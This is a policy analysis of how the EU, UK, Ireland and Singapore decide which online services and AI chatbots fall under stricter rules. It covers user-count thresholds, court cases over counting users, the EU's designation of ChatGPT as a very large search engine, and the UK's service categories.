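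Singapore has considered going further. In March 2026 a junior minister, Rahayu Mahzam, said the government was studying whether chatbots needed safeguards. In July IMDA issued guidelines that encourage providers to publish an "info card" on what a chatbot can do, how safe it is and how it uses data. IMDA said it had started with chatbots because of their scale, their frequent contact with consumers and concerns about children and mentally vulnerable users, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026). Much the same reasons would support designating a service for its reach or impact, but the guidelines are voluntary. CNA's *Singapore launches 'nutrition label' guidelines for GenAI chatbots* quotes another minister, Josephine Teo, as saying that the government would refine them as industry practices matured.

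The EU's designation of ChatGPT may add to the pressure. Dirk Hartung, a law professor in Singapore, told The Straits Times that companies would struggle to argue they could not offer Singaporean users the same protections (*EU landmark rules for ChatGPT give Singapore the blueprint*).

### Certainty, delay and ageing lists

When a regulator names the services bound by a code, companies are left with less guesswork about whether it applies to them. Tumblr saw the regulator's draft reasons, could respond to them, and knew the result more than nine months before the Code existed. Because the regulator had put its reasons in writing, a judge could check how it had applied the definition. Other platforms can also use her ruling on embedded videos to see what counts under that definition.

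Naming services took Ireland's regulator only a few months, although the usual complaint is that the whole process takes too long. The regulator opened its first formal investigation under the Code two years and eight months after it named X. Most of the remaining time went on writing the Code, giving companies time to comply and supervising them, and a law without a list would have needed those steps too. The lawsuits took up the regulator's time and money, but they did not stop the Code from taking effect.

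A list of named services is hard to keep up to date. Every service on the Irish register in September 2025 had been there since December 2023, and the only change had been Reddit's removal after a different company became its provider. Designating a whole category helps because a new video platform then comes under the Code without the regulator having to name it. But the platform's owners have to decide for themselves whether it fits the definition, as they would under the American chatbot laws.

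AI products are likely to make this problem worse, because a new feature can change a service's legal type. Even Tumblr told the regulator during its assessment that it was about to close its livestreaming section. Aldwick could add web search, shared characters and a video feed to its app in the four and a half months that the procedure took, and the regulator might have to reconsider its decision after each change.

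## How are users counted, and who checks the number?

The number of users decides which services enter the top tier of the EU's Digital Services Act, though it made no difference when Ireland's regulator named Tumblr under its video rules. A platform or search engine qualifies once it has at least 45 million "average monthly active recipients" in the EU, meaning the people who use it in a month, averaged over six months. The European Commission then designates it as a very large online platform or search engine. The provider produces the figure, the Commission can reject it, and the EU's courts can review the Commission's reasons.

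### From 45 million users to extra duties

To keep the threshold at about a tenth of the EU's population, the European Commission must adjust it if the population grows or shrinks by at least 5% from its 2020 level. That would take a change of more than 20 million people. By October 2025 the population had grown by 2.7 million, according to the Commission.

Providers have had to publish user numbers every six months since 17 February 2023. The Commission and national regulators can ask a provider to explain its calculation. Article 33 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lets the Commission base a designation on the published figure, the provider's explanations or any other information it has, so a firm cannot avoid designation by publishing nothing. If the Commission relies on anything other than the published figure, it must give the provider ten working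 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

The procedure can be quick when nobody disputes the number. Amazon announced on 17 February 2023 that its EU store had more than 45 million users. The Commission sent Amazon preliminary findings five days later. After checking that Luxembourg, where Amazon has its EU base, had no objection, it designated the store on 25 April (General Court, *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission*, 2025). The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the provider, so Amazon had about six months to comply after publishing its figure.

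Averaging gives a fast-growing service more time before the duties apply. Suppose Aldwick's chatbot has 30 million EU users in January and gains six million a month. It passes 45 million in April, but its six-month average reaches 45 million only at the end of June, when it has 60 million users. If Aldwick publishes that average at once and the Commission moves as fast as it did with Amazon, the duties begin the following January, when the chatbot will have more than 100 million users if it keeps growing at the same rate.

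The Commission considers the process fast and cites the online marketplace Temu, which it designated 13 months after Temu opened to EU shoppers in April 2023. The Commission withdraws a designation only after a service has stayed below the threshold for an uninterrupted year.

### Who counts as a user

A person is an active recipient of a platform if they see something it hosts or ask it to host something. For a search engine, they must submit a query and see results. In both cases, once a month is enough, and the person doesn't have to register, click on anything or buy anything.

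The European Parliament and Council advised in a recital that someone who uses both a website and an app should, where possible, count only once. Providers may leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking, and they do not have to follow individuals across the internet to get an exact figure. The Commission may set a counting method in a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, but has not done so.

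Providers count users in different ways. The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, updated in November 2026, gives LinkedIn 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits. The first figure leaves out people who read LinkedIn without an account, and the second can count one person many times. Booking.com is listed only as "above 45" million, and the adult site XNXX at exactly 45 million, the minimum for designation. Most of the figures, including ChatGPT's 159.1 million, come from the providers, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the methods used.

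A provider close to the threshold has an incentive to choose a counting method that gives a low number. Biometric Update's *Adult content sites maneuver to escape VLOP designation under EU's DSA* cites a report that Pornhub first gave a figure below 45 million. The Commission now lists Pornhub as above the threshold, based on its own finding.

### Zalando and the customers it could not separate

Zalando sells its own clothes and lets other sellers offer theirs through its Partner Programme. As with Shein, Zalando is a platform only because of the outside sellers. Zalando argued that only the programme's customers should count, and estimated their number at about 30 million based on the value of the partners' sales. The Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people.

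The General Court sided with the Commission against Zalando in September 2025. Courthouse News reports that the judges counted anyone who saw a product page as an active recipient. Sales were a poor measure because a shopper who looks at a partner's coat without buying it has still seen the partner's information. Some items were sold by both Zalando and its partners on a single page with the same pictures and description. Shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025).

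The court ruled that the Commission could assume all 83 million of Zalando's users had seen partners' information, because Zalando could not tell which of them had. It did not find that all of them had actually seen it. The court placed the burden of this uncertainty on Zalando, which had designed the pages and held the data.

That gives mixed services a reason to keep better records. Zalando now reports 74.5 million users for its own retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content. If the Commission accepted the second figure as a full count, and it stayed that low for a year, Zalando could ask to leave the tier. Zalando was still on the list in November 2026. It has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In *Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Peers (2026) listed the appeal as pending in February.

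### Stripchat and the visitors who left

Technius, the company behind the adult site Stripchat, reported about 31.8 million EU users in February 2023. To get this figure, it took data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic, and removed duplicate counts of people who used more than one device. It then cut the result by 49% to exclude "bounces", visitors who open one page and leave (Legal 500, *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission used the same data without the 49% cut, arrived at more than 62 million and designated Stripchat in December 2023.

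Technius lost its case at the General Court on 14 October 2026. Similarweb's count of unique visitors already left out many bounces, so Technius had in effect deducted some of them twice. Adnkronos' *Stripchat è piattaforma molto grande* reports that the judges considered the result artificially low. They also held that the Commission did not have to work out the correct bounce rate when Technius had not done so itself.

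By then Similarweb had revised its method. Its new estimate for the same months was 37.3 million, below the threshold, according to ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026). The court held that this did not make the designation unlawful, because the Commission had to decide using the information available at the time.

Stripchat had meanwhile left the tier through the ordinary procedure, by asking the Commission to withdraw the designation. The Commission agreed on 27 May 2025, after finding that the site had been below the threshold for a full year, and the extra duties ended four months later. They had applied for about 17 months, although the later estimate put Stripchat's audience below 45 million in the months the Commission had relied on to designate it. That is hard on Technius, but if a revised estimate could undo a designation, a company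 could escape its duties whenever an analytics firm changed its software.

On the day the Commission withdrew Stripchat's designation, it opened proceedings against Stripchat and three other adult sites over the protection of children, one of the general duties that smaller platforms also have, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms*. The Commission issued preliminary findings against Stripchat in March 2026. Technius has until late December 2026 to appeal against the court's judgment on points of law.

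Technius had also complained that companies could not know how to count users because the Commission had never prescribed a method. The court replied that legal certainty does not require a rule to remove all doubt, and that without a prescribed method, each provider may choose a reliable one that suits its service. TikTok and Meta won a related challenge to the annual fees that designated companies pay for their supervision. The General Court annulled their 2023 fees because the Commission had set out its counting method in the fee decisions when it should have used a delegated act. Peers notes that the Commission has appealed.

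### Size as a stand-in for risk

Amazon accepted the count of its users but objected to using a count at all. It told the General Court that a large audience does not make a shop dangerous. It argued in part that a risk in banking is "systemic" if one bank's failure can bring down others, and that online marketplaces do not depend on each other in that way. The court answered in November 2025 that the Digital Services Act addresses harm to society, which a service can cause on its own if it reaches enough people.

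Amazon also argued that the threshold covers the wrong marketplaces. It said dangerous and counterfeit goods are more common on small ones, because large ones have a reputation to protect. The judges did not need to decide whether this was true, because Amazon had conceded that illegal goods can turn up on a marketplace of any size and did not dispute that some were on its own. A good record of checking sellers does not exempt a large marketplace from the tier, because a future lapse could still expose a significant part of the EU's population to illegal goods.

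Part of Amazon's objection still holds, because the harm a service causes depends on how likely each user is to be harmed, and how badly, as well as on how many users it has. If a service with 50 million users harms one in 100,000 of them each month, it harms 500 people, while a service with two million users that harms one in 1,000 each month harms 2,000. The threshold covers only the first service. It also counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as someone who talks to it for four hours every night.

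National services raise a similar problem. A platform that everyone in Sweden used could strongly influence Swedish elections, but it would have only about a quarter of the users needed to qualify for the top tier. The court accepted this result because the top tier is meant for EU-wide risks.

Amazon proposed two alternatives. Legislators could have used qualitative criteria, such as a platform's effect on society. Or they could have treated the number as a presumption that a company may rebut, as they did in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital firms. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria before it proposed the Digital Services Act, but rejected them because judging each service individually would be slower, more expensive and less certain. The General Court rejected Amazon's argument because Amazon did not dispute that its alternatives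 would take longer and cost more.

The court applied a lenient standard. Because legislators have wide discretion over complex social and economic choices, Amazon had to show that the threshold was manifestly inappropriate. The ruling establishes that 45 million users is a lawful proxy for risk, but not that it is a good one. The argument that a numerical threshold provides certainty also looks weaker after the Stripchat case, in which one set of traffic data produced both 31.8 million and 62 million users. But arguing over a bounce rate is still easier than arguing over a platform's effect on society. Amazon's appeal and the Commission's cross-appeal were both pending in February 2026.

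In its November 2025 review, the Commission called the threshold "well calibrated". It noted that it had designated more services than it originally expected, ranging from app stores to adult sites. That is evidence that the threshold covers a broad range of services, but to find out whether it catches the most harmful ones, the Commission would have to compare designated services with those below the threshold.

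### Counting a chatbot's users

Now suppose that people in the EU use 70 million accounts on Aldwick's chatbot in an average month, and that the Commission regards the chatbot as a search engine because it can search the web. The users of 16 million of those accounts never trigger a search. Of the other 54 million, five million are second accounts, held by people who use one account on their phone and another on their laptop. Another eight million belong to people who reach the chatbot only through a travel company's app, none of whom has a second account.

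| What Aldwick counts | Calculation | Millions | In the top tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All active accounts | 70 | 70 | Yes |
| Accounts that search | 70 − 16 | 54 | Yes |
| People who search | 70 − 16 − 5 | 49 | Yes |
| Accounts that search, without the travel app | 70 − 16 − 8 | 46 | Yes |
| People who search, without the travel app | 70 − 16 − 5 − 8 | 41 | No |

Aldwick has a good case for excluding the 16 million accounts that never search, because only users who have submitted a query count as a search engine's active recipients. The Zalando judgment would weaken that case only if Aldwick could not tell these accounts from the rest. A chatbot's servers can record each time it calls a search tool, so Aldwick should find it easier to tell its users apart than Zalando did.

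The second accounts are harder to remove from the count. Aldwick could identify them by matching phone numbers or payment cards, but it isn't required to track people for this purpose. It could therefore honestly publish either 54 million or 49 million, both of which are above the threshold.

Aldwick might also try Technius's approach and deduct people who closed the chatbot before reading the answer. A 10% deduction would lower its count from 49 million to 44.1 million and take the chatbot out of the tier. After the Stripchat judgment, Aldwick would need evidence for the 10% and would have to show that its starting figure did not already exclude the same people.

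### Other firms' apps and software agents

The total then depends on whether the eight million people who use the travel company's app count as Aldwick's users. If the app opens Aldwick's chatbot under Aldwick's name and terms, it looks like another interface to Aldwick's service, and the recital on counting people once assumes that a service can have several interfaces. If the travel company has instead built its own assistant and only buys answers from Aldwick through an API, the assistant is arguably the travel company's service. The eight million would then count towards the travel company's total, if at all.

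The recital excludes some indirect use, but legislators had in mind people who come across a platform's content through a link or a search engine's index, which does not by itself make them users of the platform. A traveller who asks Aldwick's model a question and reads its reply interacts with the model much more directly.

If API customers were left out, the count could miss a very large audience. If Aldwick supplied 30 companies with three million users each, its model could reach up to 90 million people while each company stayed far below 45 million. Including them would be difficult in practice, because Aldwick may see only a stream of requests from the travel company and be unable to tell whether a thousand questions came from one person or a thousand. The travel company knows who its customers are, but may not know which questions led to a web search. The Commission can ask platforms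 and search engines to explain their figures, but the travel company may be neither.

Users of an AI feature can be overcounted when the feature is part of a larger product. Suppose a word processor has 60 million EU users, and ten million of them open a panel that answers questions from the web. If the maker keeps no record of who opens the panel, the reasoning in Zalando could support counting all 60 million. With such a record, the count is ten million, which is too low for designation.

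The definition of an active recipient is hard to apply to people who use software agents, which carry out tasks for them. A customer might ask Aldwick's agent to plan a holiday, and the agent might run 300 searches and return one itinerary. Aldwick could argue that the customer is not an active recipient, having typed no search query and seen no list of results. The Commission could reply that the customer's instruction was the query and that the itinerary presents what the agent found. If five million of Aldwick's 49 million users searched only in this way, leaving them out would reduce the total to 44 million.

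Agents also affect the count for the sites they visit. An agent looking for a coat may read hundreds of pages on Zalando and show its owner three. Zalando may exclude the agent from its count as a bot, and the owner may never visit the site. As more people shop this way, a platform's official user count could fall even if its sales held steady. If agents were mistaken for human visitors, the count could rise instead.

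The Commission could settle some of these questions with a delegated act on how to count users. In its 2025 review, it concluded that the Act's categories could keep up with changes in technology, but said it might have to reconsider because of generative AI in its next evaluation, due by 17 November 2027.

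## Why did the EU classify ChatGPT as a search engine?

ChatGPT had enough EU users to qualify for the top tier of the Digital Services Act almost a year before the European Commission designated it. The Commission also had to decide what type of service ChatGPT was. It resembles a search engine when it searches the web and writes up what it finds, but people also use it for many things that involve no search.

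### From user figures to designation

OpenAI publishes an EU user figure for ChatGPT's search feature alone. For the six months to March 2025, that figure was just below the threshold of 45 million users, according to Search Engine Land. The newest figure, from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is more than four times the threshold.

| Six months to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search (millions) | Multiple of the threshold |
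|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 | 0.9 |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 | 2.7 |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 | 3.5 |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 | 4.1 |

OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million in October 2025. The Commission replied that it was assessing the information and that a large language model could fall under the Act if it was part of a designated service (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*). The reply did not settle whether the Commission could designate ChatGPT itself.

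In February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission aimed to finish by the end of March. Stieffatre reports in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* that a Commission source compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can send people to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

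The Commission missed its target. It was still deciding on 27 April, when OpenAI published the figure of 159.1 million users (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). A Commission spokesman had said that language models needed case-by-case analysis. TechRepublic's *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act* took this to mean that passing 45 million users would not automatically place a model in the tier.

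The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, about ten months after OpenAI first published a figure above the threshold. The same interval was just over two months for Amazon's store, whose type was not in doubt. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, though some news reports, such as The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026), give the end of December.

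OpenAI does not appear to have challenged the decision in court. Companies have a little over two months to do so, and no challenge seems to have become public by early December. OpenAI told PYMNTS (*ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*) that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service" under the Act and that it was preparing to comply. Arguing otherwise would have been awkward, because OpenAI's own transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as subject to the Act's general duties for search engines since 2024 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

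### Does a written answer count as a search result?

Article 3(j) of the Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" (Prighter, *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*). They must be able to enter a query on any subject, and the service must return "results in any format in which information related to the requested content" appears.

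Suppose someone asks Aldwick's chatbot which trains run from Lyon to Turin on Sundays. The chatbot sends a query to a search provider, reads five web pages and writes a paragraph with links to two of them. The person has entered a query, the chatbot has searched the web, and the paragraph contains the information requested. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that the definition of a search engine doesn't require a list of links.

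Recital 119 of the AI Act supports this reading. It says that the Digital Services Act should be read in a technology-neutral way, and gives the example that a chatbot may be used to provide a search engine when it searches websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and generates a single output from several sources. A recital guides interpretation but creates no duties, and this one belongs to a later law than the Digital Services Act.

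Websites can block ChatGPT's search tool, so it does not search everything. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that the words "in principle" in the definition allow for such gaps. Google's search engine is also incomplete, and they cite an estimate that it indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. Google and Bing also now include AI-written summaries in their results. If services that write answers fell outside the definition, Google could escape its duties by removing the links and keeping the summaries.

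Other lawyers doubt that ChatGPT is an intermediary. The Act lists three kinds of intermediary service: those that transmit information, those that store it temporarily to speed up transmission, and those that host it at a user's request. Joan Barata, a law professor in Porto, told Jahangir that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of them. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that search engines and chatbots are both hosts because they store what users type. This argument for covering ChatGPT is strained, since most of the concern is about what it writes. But Barata's objection would also apply to Google Search, which fits the three kinds little better, and the Act is clearly meant to cover search engines.

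Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, raises an objection specific to ChatGPT in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*. He argues that the law treats an intermediary as essentially neutral towards other people's content, whereas ChatGPT appears to create most of its output itself, more like a publisher. Bassini accepts that the words "any format" favour the Commission, but notes that legislators chose them in 2022, before generative AI mattered much to how people find information.

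His objection is weakest when the chatbot closely summarises pages it cites, as with the train times. It is stronger when the chatbot reads three pages about a medicine and then advises someone to stop taking it, though none of the pages recommended that. The definition covers the search in both cases, but the advice is hard to describe as a search result.

According to Verfassungsblog, no court had interpreted the definition of a search engine for generative AI by February 2026. Verfassungsblog expected the Commission to look at what a service does, because the Commission had already put substance above formal classification when it fined X €120 million in December 2025. That decision concerned who counted as X's provider, so it supports this expectation only indirectly. If OpenAI has accepted the label, the first ruling may not come until another AI company challenges its own designation.

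### Why the platform category fits badly

An online platform stores information at a user's request and spreads it to the public, meaning a potentially unlimited number of people. Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, fit this definition. Reddit's users post to communities, and Roblox's users publish games for others to play.

ChatGPT stores people's prompts but does not publish them. Users can create a link that lets anyone who has it read a conversation, but ChatGPT has no public feed or directory of these conversations. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that shared links therefore do not meet the definition of a platform. They add that Meta has begun to share some users' chatbot conversations publicly, which arguably makes its chatbot a platform.

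The best argument for calling ChatGPT a platform is based on custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. Their makers can list them publicly for any registered user to find and use. Lorente and Gardhouse think this meets the definition, so they would classify ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether 45 million people in the EU use custom GPTs. OpenAI could also invoke the Act's exception for a minor feature that cannot work without the main service.

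Stan argues the platform label would have given OpenAI a liability shield, which protects hosts from some claims over their users' content. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI integrates advertisements into ChatGPT’s image generation feature* says regulators chose the search label to deny OpenAI this protection. The Commission did not mention liability in its announcement. The shield might also have been of limited use, because hosting means storing what a user provides, which describes a custom GPT's instructions more naturally than an answer that ChatGPT wrote.

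The label may matter more for advertising. The Act restricts how platforms use sensitive personal data to target ads, and TechCentral.ie suggests that ChatGPT may avoid those restrictions because it is classified as a search engine. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 European markets a week before the designation, and it matches them to the topic of the conversation, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026).

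### How much of ChatGPT does the designation cover?

In a two-sentence explanation, the Commission said that ChatGPT can respond to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". It did not say whether the resulting duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web.

The other evidence is mixed on whether the designation covers all of ChatGPT or only its search function. In July, The Next Web's *ChatGPT is about to become the first AI chatbot* relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to designate the search function. The European Commission's list names the service as "ChatGPT", but the user figure beside it counts only people who use search. The full decision might settle the matter, but on 6 November it was still listed as not yet available, as was the May 2024 decision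 on Temu.

The European Commission had already used the term "hybrid service" for WhatsApp in January 2026. WhatsApp combines private messaging with Channels, which broadcasts updates to a wide audience. The Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) says that Channels is an online platform but private messaging is not. Before designating WhatsApp, the Commission worked out how many people used Channels rather than private messaging, according to Agence Europe's *WhatsApp named 26th Very Large Online Platform by DSA*. It counted 51.7 million Channels users, although it lists the designation under WhatsApp's name.

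Snapchat is a similar case. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the Commission designated its social network but not its messaging service. The list can therefore name a whole product when the designation covers only part of it. If ChatGPT follows this pattern, its search would be in the top tier but plain chat would not.

ChatGPT is harder to divide than WhatsApp because people choose to open a WhatsApp channel, whereas ChatGPT automatically determines whether a question needs a search. Suppose a 15-year-old asks Aldwick's chatbot how to lose weight quickly, and it answers from its training. She asks which diet works fastest, and it searches the web. She then asks for a meal plan, and it writes one without searching again. If the duties applied only to replies that used search, they would cover only the second reply, even though the same model wrote all three and the second may have shaped the third.

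Lorente and Gardhouse cite a finding that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries, so a narrow reading would also leave more than half of queries outside the designation. It would give the provider a reason to make the chatbot search less often, even though searching can make its answers more accurate and lets people check the sources.

Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest another way to cover plain chat. The Act requires a designated provider to assess the risks from its service and from "related systems", and they argue that the chat function may be one of these. OpenAI would then have to consider, for example, whether long conversations harm teenagers' mental health, even if the Commission had designated only the search engine. In August, the Commission said that the designation gave it power to investigate the functions behind the three services and "where applicable, any related system".

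This argument is stronger for ChatGPT than it would be for WhatsApp, because ChatGPT's search and chat run in the same conversation, and what someone says in one part can affect the answers in another. WhatsApp's private messages and channels share an app, but what a user writes to a friend does not generate the text of a channel. Still, the words "where applicable" leave room for OpenAI to reply that a related system has to serve the search engine in some way, and that ChatGPT does not help anyone search when it writes a poem or acts as a friend.

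If OpenAI won that argument, it would probably still have to examine the underlying model, because, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note, the model's training and design also affect search answers. A tendency to agree with users, for instance, could distort a summary of medical websites as well as a private conversation. OpenAI would have to address this tendency where it affected search, and changing the model to do so might also improve private conversations. OpenAI could more easily leave harms specific to companionship, such as emotional dependence, out of its assessment.

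Bassini also treats the question as open. He expects the Commission to be able to require measures within ChatGPT itself to protect users' mental wellbeing, possibly including emergency mechanisms for users at immediate risk. Such measures would help little if they worked only during web searches, because a person in crisis may never ask anything that requires one.

### A chatbot that never searches

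Aldwick's companion app has no search function, so its plain chat can't be related to a search engine within the app. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the Act could still cover such a chatbot, because a model absorbs patterns from much of the public web during training and can then answer questions on almost any subject. They cite research showing that fairly simple mathematical operations can recover some facts from a model's parameters, which they compare to looking up an entry in a search engine's index.

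The comparison does not fit the wording of the law, though it captures why people use both products. The definition requires a search of websites, and a model without a search tool searches none when it answers. The AI Act's recital likewise describes chatbots as search engines only "to the extent that" they search. The Digital Services Act also counts someone as a search engine's user only if they have seen information "indexed and presented" on it. Answering questions on thousands of subjects does not make a product a search engine, since an encyclopedia can do that too.

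A chatbot without search would therefore probably stay outside the search category, however many people used it. It could still count as a platform if it let users share characters or conversations publicly. Otherwise, the EU rules would probably not cover it, much as the UK's Online Safety Act does not cover Aldwick's original companion app.

### Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Perplexity

Other companies' assistants can search the web too. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* concludes from the ChatGPT decision that a service's function matters more than its label. It advises firms whose products have search features to prepare for designation before they reach the threshold. In November 2026 the only search engines on the Commission's list were Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT.

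Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot may already be partly in the top tier. The AI Act's *Recital 118*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, states that an AI model built into a designated platform or search engine is subject to the Digital Services Act's risk-management rules. Google Search's designation should therefore cover the summaries Gemini writes there, and Bing's should cover Copilot's answers. The Commission acted on a similar basis in January 2026, when it began investigating Grok as part of X, a designated platform.

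It is less clear whether the existing designations of Google Search and Bing cover the separate Gemini and Copilot apps. AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* treats Copilot as embedded in a search engine, Gemini as part of Google's services and ChatGPT as a standalone application. The more an app works as another way to use Google Search or Bing, the easier it is to include. If it is a separate service, the Commission would need to find that at least 45 million people in the EU use its search function before designating it.

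Perplexity and Anthropic's Claude are not part of a designated search engine, so each would need its own designation. Perplexity is the simpler case because its main purpose is to answer questions from the web. Claude is more like ChatGPT, since people also use it to write, program and talk. If either reached 45 million search users, the ChatGPT decision would make it hard for the company to argue that a written answer is not a search result, but the company could still dispute how much of its product the designation covered.

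### Could ChatGPT become a gatekeeper?

The search label may also matter under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large firms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The law applies to certain core services, and the list reproduced by Hannes Snellman includes search engines and virtual assistants but has no separate entry for generative AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation for OpenAI "no longer looks far-fetched" now that the Commission has called ChatGPT a search engine.

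The Digital Markets Act did not cover OpenAI when the Commission designated ChatGPT in August, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Bringing OpenAI under that law would take a separate decision under a more demanding test, which also depends on the company's financial size and how many businesses use the service.

For now, the Digital Markets Act may help OpenAI. In July 2026 the Commission specified what search data Google must share with rivals, and it entitled AI services with online search to receive that data. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has asked the General Court to annul the decision. If the decision stands, OpenAI could benefit from Google's data because ChatGPT offers online search, even though it also has a search engine's duties under the Digital Services Act.

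The Commission may yet revise the categories themselves. On 4 December 2026 it asked for evidence for the 2027 evaluation of the Digital Services Act. The evaluation will examine the range of services the Act covers. Responses are due by 22 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*.

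## Can a small but dangerous service be brought in?

The top tier of the EU's Digital Services Act starts at 45 million users, so regulators can't add a smaller service to it, however strong the evidence of harm. The UK's Online Safety Act deals with this weakness by giving every service it covers some basic duties and reserving extra ones for large services. A Canadian bill would instead let the cabinet regulate a small chatbot it considers dangerous.

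### The UK's three categories

Under the Online Safety Act, a service of any size must deal with illegal content and, if children are likely to use it, with content harmful to them. Larger services can also fall into categories with extra duties. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* gives the thresholds, which ministers set by regulations in 2025.

| Category | Kind of service | Average monthly UK users | What else the service must have |
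|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User-to-user | More than 34 million | A system that recommends content |
| 1 | User-to-user | More than 7 million | A recommender system and a way to forward or share users' content |
| 2A | Search engine | More than 7 million | Nothing, but some single-topic search engines are exempt |
| 2B | User-to-user | More than 3 million | Direct messages between users |

According to Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026), a service must stay above the threshold for at least six months, but Ofcom can assess a newer service on the period since its launch.

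Category 1 carries the most extra duties. WiredGov's *Ofcom's Additional Duties for Category 1 Services* describes 19 measures Ofcom has proposed. Platforms would have to let adults choose to hide content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, or to see a warning first. They would also have to offer optional identity checks, let verified users limit contact with unverified accounts, and usually notify a recognised news publisher before acting against its content. Services in every category must publish their first transparency reports by summer 2027, according to Ofcom's *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025).

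### Why small sites stayed out of Category 1

The original bill required a Category 1 service to meet two conditions, one about its number of users and one about its functions. In July 2023 the House of Lords backed an amendment from Baroness Morgan, a Conservative peer, that would make either condition enough. Her supporters wanted Category 1 to include small forums that encourage suicide or spread hatred. The government accepted the principle, and the final Act allows but doesn't require ministers to set conditions without a minimum number of users.

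Ofcom sent ministers its research and advice in February 2024. It recommended minimum audiences for all three categories, and the government adopted them.

The Act's wording favoured that choice. Before setting the Category 1 conditions, ministers had to consider how a service's user numbers and functions affect "how easily, quickly and widely" content spreads. A forum with 20,000 members cannot spread anything very widely, however dangerous its posts are. For Categories 2A and 2B, by contrast, the Act required ministers to consider the level of risk of harm.

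Suicide-prevention charities, including Samaritans, objected that the government had discarded the change Parliament made. A person in crisis may seek out a small forum because it offers what large platforms remove. Critics can point to the register Ofcom published in July 2026, which lists Uber Eats, the car marketplace Autotrader and the exercise app Strava in Category 2B, while Ofcom has no power to add a suicide forum with fewer than three million users.

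Ofcom says in its FAQs that it can still act against smaller, risky services, because they all have the basic duties. In April 2025 it opened its first investigation into a single provider under the Act, which ran a suicide forum. Encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK, so such a forum must act on posts that do this, whatever its category.

The extra duties would also do little to help the members of such a forum. Members come to read about suicide, so few would use a button that hides posts about it, and the duty to protect news publishers would help them even less.

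The critics have a better case on content that is harmful but legal. If a small site for adults hosts legal posts that praise extreme dieting, its basic duties may not cover them, and it doesn't have to offer the tools that Category 1 would require. But those tools are optional for users, so Parliament's change could have closed only part of this gap. Stronger duties for small sites would probably have protected more people than putting them in Category 1.

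### Wikipedia's challenge

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made the opposite complaint, that the thresholds could catch a large service that posed little danger. The foundation and a volunteer editor asked the High Court to strike down regulation 3, which sets the Category 1 conditions.

Wikipedia's volunteers often write under pseudonyms and correct each other's work. Wikimedia feared that the identity rules would let verified users shut out unverified volunteers, including those trying to fix a false or abusive edit. Verifying everyone could expose editors who need to stay anonymous.

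Judge Johnson (2025), in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, dismissed Wikimedia's challenge to the Online Safety Act thresholds on 11 August 2025. Ofcom had not yet decided whether Wikipedia was in Category 1, so the court did not have to rule on how the Category 1 duties would affect it. Johnson warned that the government did not have permission to impose rules that would seriously impede Wikipedia. If Ofcom placed Wikipedia in Category 1 and the duties proved unworkable, ministers might have to change the regulations or create an exemption. Zar, in *High Court dismisses Wikimedia's challenge to Online Safety Act thresholds*, says the judgment leaves room for future challenges.

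The case delayed the register by about a year, according to Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*. Ofcom sent companies provisional decisions in March 2026 and published the register in July. The register lists 11 services in Category 1, including Facebook, TikTok, Roblox and Reddit.

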